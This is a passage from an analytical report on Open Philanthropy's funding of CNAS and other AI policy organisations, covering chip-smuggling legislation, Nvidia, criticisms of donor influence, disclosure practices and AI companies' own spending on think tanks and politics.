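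Foster, however, has said that Nvidia privately told him the tracking in his bill was technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report. Nvidia has since weakened its own objection. Faisal reported that on 30 November it announced it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. This is close to what Grunewald and Fist had asked chip designers to do, but Nvidia acted when Congress was about to require something similar.

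### Would the policies have come anyway?

Many other people were working on the same ideas. IAPS published a study of location verification for AI chips in 2024, before CNAS's primer. RAND, a large research institute, published work on controls built into chips in January 2024, the same month as *Secure, Governable Chips*. Foster had been a physicist and had designed chips before he entered politics, so he could judge the technology himself. Even if CNAS had published nothing, he and Huizenga could have found enough material for a bill.

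Open Philanthropy's influence is harder to dismiss, because it also funded RAND and CSET. A bill that took nothing from CNAS might still have drawn on the work of another grantee. But groups with a different outlook also wanted the bill. The day before the committee vote, FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, urged members to support it in an *Action Alert* (2026). Tougher enforcement was also popular in general. A month later, the same committee voted 44 to 0 to allow ten years for bringing cases over export violations, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

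Support in Congress did not stop the administration from loosening the controls. In April 2025 it halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the export limits, but it allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The US government still licenses H200 sales to China case by case, though Nvidia has stopped selling the chip there.

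The H200 decision conflicted with the CNAS project's stated aim of preserving American advantage in computing hardware. It also reduced the value of catching smugglers, because a Chinese company that can legally buy an H200 has less reason to pay a smuggler for the older H100. Most of the reported smuggling that Grunewald and Fist studied involved the H100.

Criminal cases and a scandal then did much to revive the bills. A week before the House committee voted on the Chip Security Act, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed a relationship with a woman whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the news made the bills more likely to pass.

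On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Until the first indictments in 2025, Nvidia had argued that no such smuggling was taking place. In his opening statement, Scott complained of smuggling, foreign intermediaries and remote access to chips (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Fist and Grunewald had been writing about these problems since 2023. But Scott first signalled his support for the bills on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

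## What do critics say about this funding, and what are the replies?

On 13 October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington*. He found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in policy jobs. Horizon had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

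*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, each had one of these fellows. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal had proposed licences for advanced AI models a month earlier, and Rounds later introduced the bill to reward people who report chip smuggling. Someone who works in a senator's office is much closer to the drafting than someone who publishes a paper at CNAS, though this does not show that a fellow drafted either proposal.

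CNAS was a small part of the article. Bordelon singled out the October 2020 grant for Scharre's projects, although Open Philanthropy had already awarded CNAS about 40 times as much in July 2022. He also covered Open Philanthropy's funding of CSET and RAND, which have both had closer contact with the White House than CNAS has.

| Recipient | Reported funding | Main route into government |
|---|---|---|
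| Horizon | $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy to start; $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 | Fellows inside Congress and federal agencies |
| CSET | $97 million from Open Philanthropy, 2019 to 2021 | Senior staff who joined the Biden White House |
| RAND | $25 million from Open Philanthropy | Analysis for the Biden White House |
| CNAS | $13.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI, 2017 to 2025 | Reports, testimony and advice to officials |

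The figures for Horizon come from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and the figure for CSET comes from the same outlet's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The figure for RAND comes from The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and now runs RAND, said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". The evidence linking CNAS to any rule or order is much weaker.

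### Present harms and speculative ones

Two of the critics in Bordelon's Politico article thought the money was turning Congress towards speculative dangers and away from harms that AI already causes. They were Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. Congressional staff can draft only so many bills in a session, so work on rogue superintelligence leaves them less time for biased hiring software. The article added that rules on present harms would restrict technology companies sooner, so delaying those rules would benefit the companies.

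Replying to a similar attack in 2025, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. This reply defends the concern about catastrophe but doesn't answer the complaint about attention.

Alexander Berger, the grantmaker's chief executive, came closer to answering the critics in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said philanthropy should take up causes that have a strong ethical argument but may never win a majority of voters or attract a market. He and his colleagues had thought the danger from AI was unlikely but the stakes were enormous. This is a reasonable case for spending the money, but it partly supports the critics' point, since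 the aim is to win attention for a cause most voters might not have chosen.

The complaint fits CNAS poorly. CNAS is a defence think tank, and without Open Philanthropy's money its staff would probably have written more about ships and drones, not more about hiring software. Scharre's testimony was mostly about how the Pentagon buys weapons. The complaint best fits the 2023 submission in which CNAS researchers asked the White House for a regulator of frontier AI, but that was one response to a public consultation.

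### Ties to AI companies

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was inserting staff into Congress who might write the laws on AI, which he called "a conflict of interest." Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that each fellow's host decides what the fellow works on. It also said it does not screen applicants for ideology. It has placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

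Stretton's objection depends on Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies, since it is not one itself. Moskovitz donated to OpenAI in its early years and later fell out with its leaders. In 2021 he was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, and he sat in on the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

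Critics cite licensing more often than any other policy as a favour to such companies. Lawyers and safety tests cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so a licensing requirement can protect the companies that already lead. Senator Ted Cruz argued more broadly, in a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that President Biden's AI order protected established companies. Supporters of licensing reply that small companies would be exempt. Scharre's plan, for instance, would have covered only companies training the most capable models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

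Each side may be right about a different period. At first the burden would fall on the leading companies. But as Scharre's own report explained, training gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would eventually apply to smaller developers too. The leaders would already have licences and staff who knew the rules.

Anthropic's interests overlap more clearly with CNAS's work on chips. In 2025 the company urged the Trump administration to keep Biden's export controls, while CNAS researchers were writing about how to enforce such controls. But the industry is divided over them. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued that a lack of advanced chips is not holding American companies back.

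Moskovitz had pledged any returns from his Anthropic shares to philanthropy. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). The stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025 and was worth billions when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Washington Examiner describes the nonprofit as Moskovitz's own charity, but his spokesman declined to name it.

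The transfer came before CNAS's June 2025 award but well after the July 2022 one, so when CNAS began its AI project, the main donor behind it owned part of a company that the project's researchers would soon propose to regulate. This was a real conflict of interest, but there is little sign that it affected CNAS's recommendations, since a regulator with power to enforce minimum standards would have constrained Anthropic before almost any other company.

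Moskovitz has also criticised the company, telling the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Others in AI safety have gone further. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to "get everyone killed". These people seem unlikely to be working on Anthropic's behalf.

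The financial connection may still grow stronger. Smith calls the grantmaker a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to handle much of the money they give away, though Berger told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." The technology site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' share prices, because the next large donors will be their shareholders. CNAS's grants so far almost certainly came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. A renewal in 2028 might come from other money, and outsiders will find it hard to tell unless the funder discloses the source.

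### Who discloses what

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, was among those who told Bordelon that the links were not properly disclosed. The law partly explains this gap for staff placed in federal agencies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits and universities lend staff to the government while continuing to pay them, and agencies need not report these loans to the government's central personnel office. In July 2024 Cruz asked four agencies to identify their borrowed staff, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. He argued that without such lists the public could not know who was paying the people who carried out Biden's AI order.

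CNAS discloses much more than that. It publishes a list of its donors every year, and its policy is to refuse anonymous gifts, with occasional exceptions for individuals. CNAS thanks Open Philanthropy by name in several of its AI reports, including one on global computing power. Open Philanthropy also lists its grants to CNAS publicly, though in vague terms.

CNAS's disclosure is weakest in testimony, since Scharre's 2023 and 2024 statements to Congress did not name Open Philanthropy. CNAS broke no rule, and it could fix the problem by adding a sentence to each witness's statement. The complaint about disclosure therefore has some merit, but it is much weaker against CNAS than against unreported staff loans.

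### What CNAS's independence policy can rule out

When asked about its donors, CNAS points to its policy on intellectual independence. Its spokesman Cole Stevens did so in 2021, when Responsible Statecraft asked whether companies funded CNAS because they already agreed with it or whether their money led CNAS to agree with them. Under the policy, CNAS keeps sole editorial control over its work and takes no institutional positions, so each publication gives only its authors' views. CNAS also sends every donor an acceptance letter that makes this editorial control a condition of the gift.

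If CNAS keeps to these terms, a donor cannot rewrite a report, block it or dictate its conclusion. Neither Cruz nor the Washington Examiner has produced evidence that Open Philanthropy tried to do any of this at CNAS.

But a donor can get much of what it wants by choosing whom to pay. Suppose a think tank employs two analysts. One wants the government to license advanced AI, and the other thinks licences would give China the lead. A foundation that favours licensing pays for three years of work by the first analyst and none by the second, who leaves. The first analyst publishes ten reports and believes everything in them. The think tank has followed its independence policy throughout, but Congress has received ten arguments for licensing and none against it.

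Open Philanthropy's first grant to CNAS was a case of selection of this kind, because it backed Danzig for a worry it already shared. CNAS's policy also allows for this, since CNAS promises to spend donors' money as they wish. On the same web page, CNAS tells companies that corporate partners "shape strategic policy conversations". The prospect of renewal may also matter, since the current award runs until about mid-2028 and the staff it pays for know what the funder cares about.

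Still, the CNAS project's shift in focus towards rivalry with China suggests that CNAS had a good deal of freedom, or at least that Open Philanthropy did not mind the change.

### Political attacks since 2024

In September 2024 Senator Cruz sent Matheny five questions about RAND's part in drafting Biden's AI order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). In a July letter he had claimed large AI companies were shaping policy from inside the administration. But his evidence about Moskovitz was a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows in government, which does not show that an AI company was directing them.

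The Washington Examiner later reported that one Horizon fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. That bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

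In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published documents showing that Matheny, then in the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan later helped restrict chip exports. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for a presidential adviser. Buchanan said that he had complied with all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, but added that some critics think this gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates.

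Critics on the left have made a similar case about CSET. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argued that the October 2022 chip controls showed every sign of being directed by CSET, and objected that they escalated economic hostility towards China. The charge is more plausible against CSET than it would be against CNAS, because Tarun Chhabra moved from CSET to the National Security Council.

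David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the whole field in November 2025, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". He drew on work by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who named Open Philanthropy as by far its largest donor. As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in too many ways for the poll to show how American donors affected public opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise.

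Nvidia's lobbyists used much the same language against proposals like Banks's, presenting the Republican bills as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers", according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name for promoting AI "doom". That month Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, accused organisations that warn about AI of depending on Anthropic's allies.

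Neither Cruz's July letter nor the Examiner's reports on Horizon and CSET mention CNAS. A Pentagon memo, *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), lists it among 22 institutions that lost a total of 93 fellowships for military officers. CNAS lost two. Yale, Princeton, Brookings and the Atlantic Council are also on the list, so Open Philanthropy's money is unlikely to be the reason CNAS was included.

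### Money from the companies themselves

AI companies also pay think tanks directly. In August 2026 OpenAI divided $1 million among 14 research projects, an average of about $71,000 each, and added up to $1 million in credits for using its models. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute among the recipients. Open Philanthropy's June 2025 award to CNAS was about eight times the total cash OpenAI gave the 14 projects.

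OpenAI chose projects on economic opportunity and society's resilience to AI, such as a study of workforce disruption and a new benefits system. The recipients may reach any conclusion on those subjects, but OpenAI, which also has products to sell, chose which subjects to fund, just as Open Philanthropy did.

OpenAI, Anthropic and a few industry figures gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is more than 13 times what Open Philanthropy has given CNAS for AI work since 2017. Anthropic can therefore pursue its interests in Washington openly and on a large scale, without relying on a think tank supported by one of its early investors.

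A company can also influence research without paying for it. In *Steven Adler reports that NVIDIA is attempting to stifle pro-export-control speech*, Adler describes widespread fear among think-tank researchers who publish work against Nvidia's interests, and rumours of attempts to get people fired. He found no proof of wrongdoing. But CNAS has also taken money from the chip industry, and a foundation that doesn't sell chips is a safer source of funds for a study of how Nvidia's products reach China.
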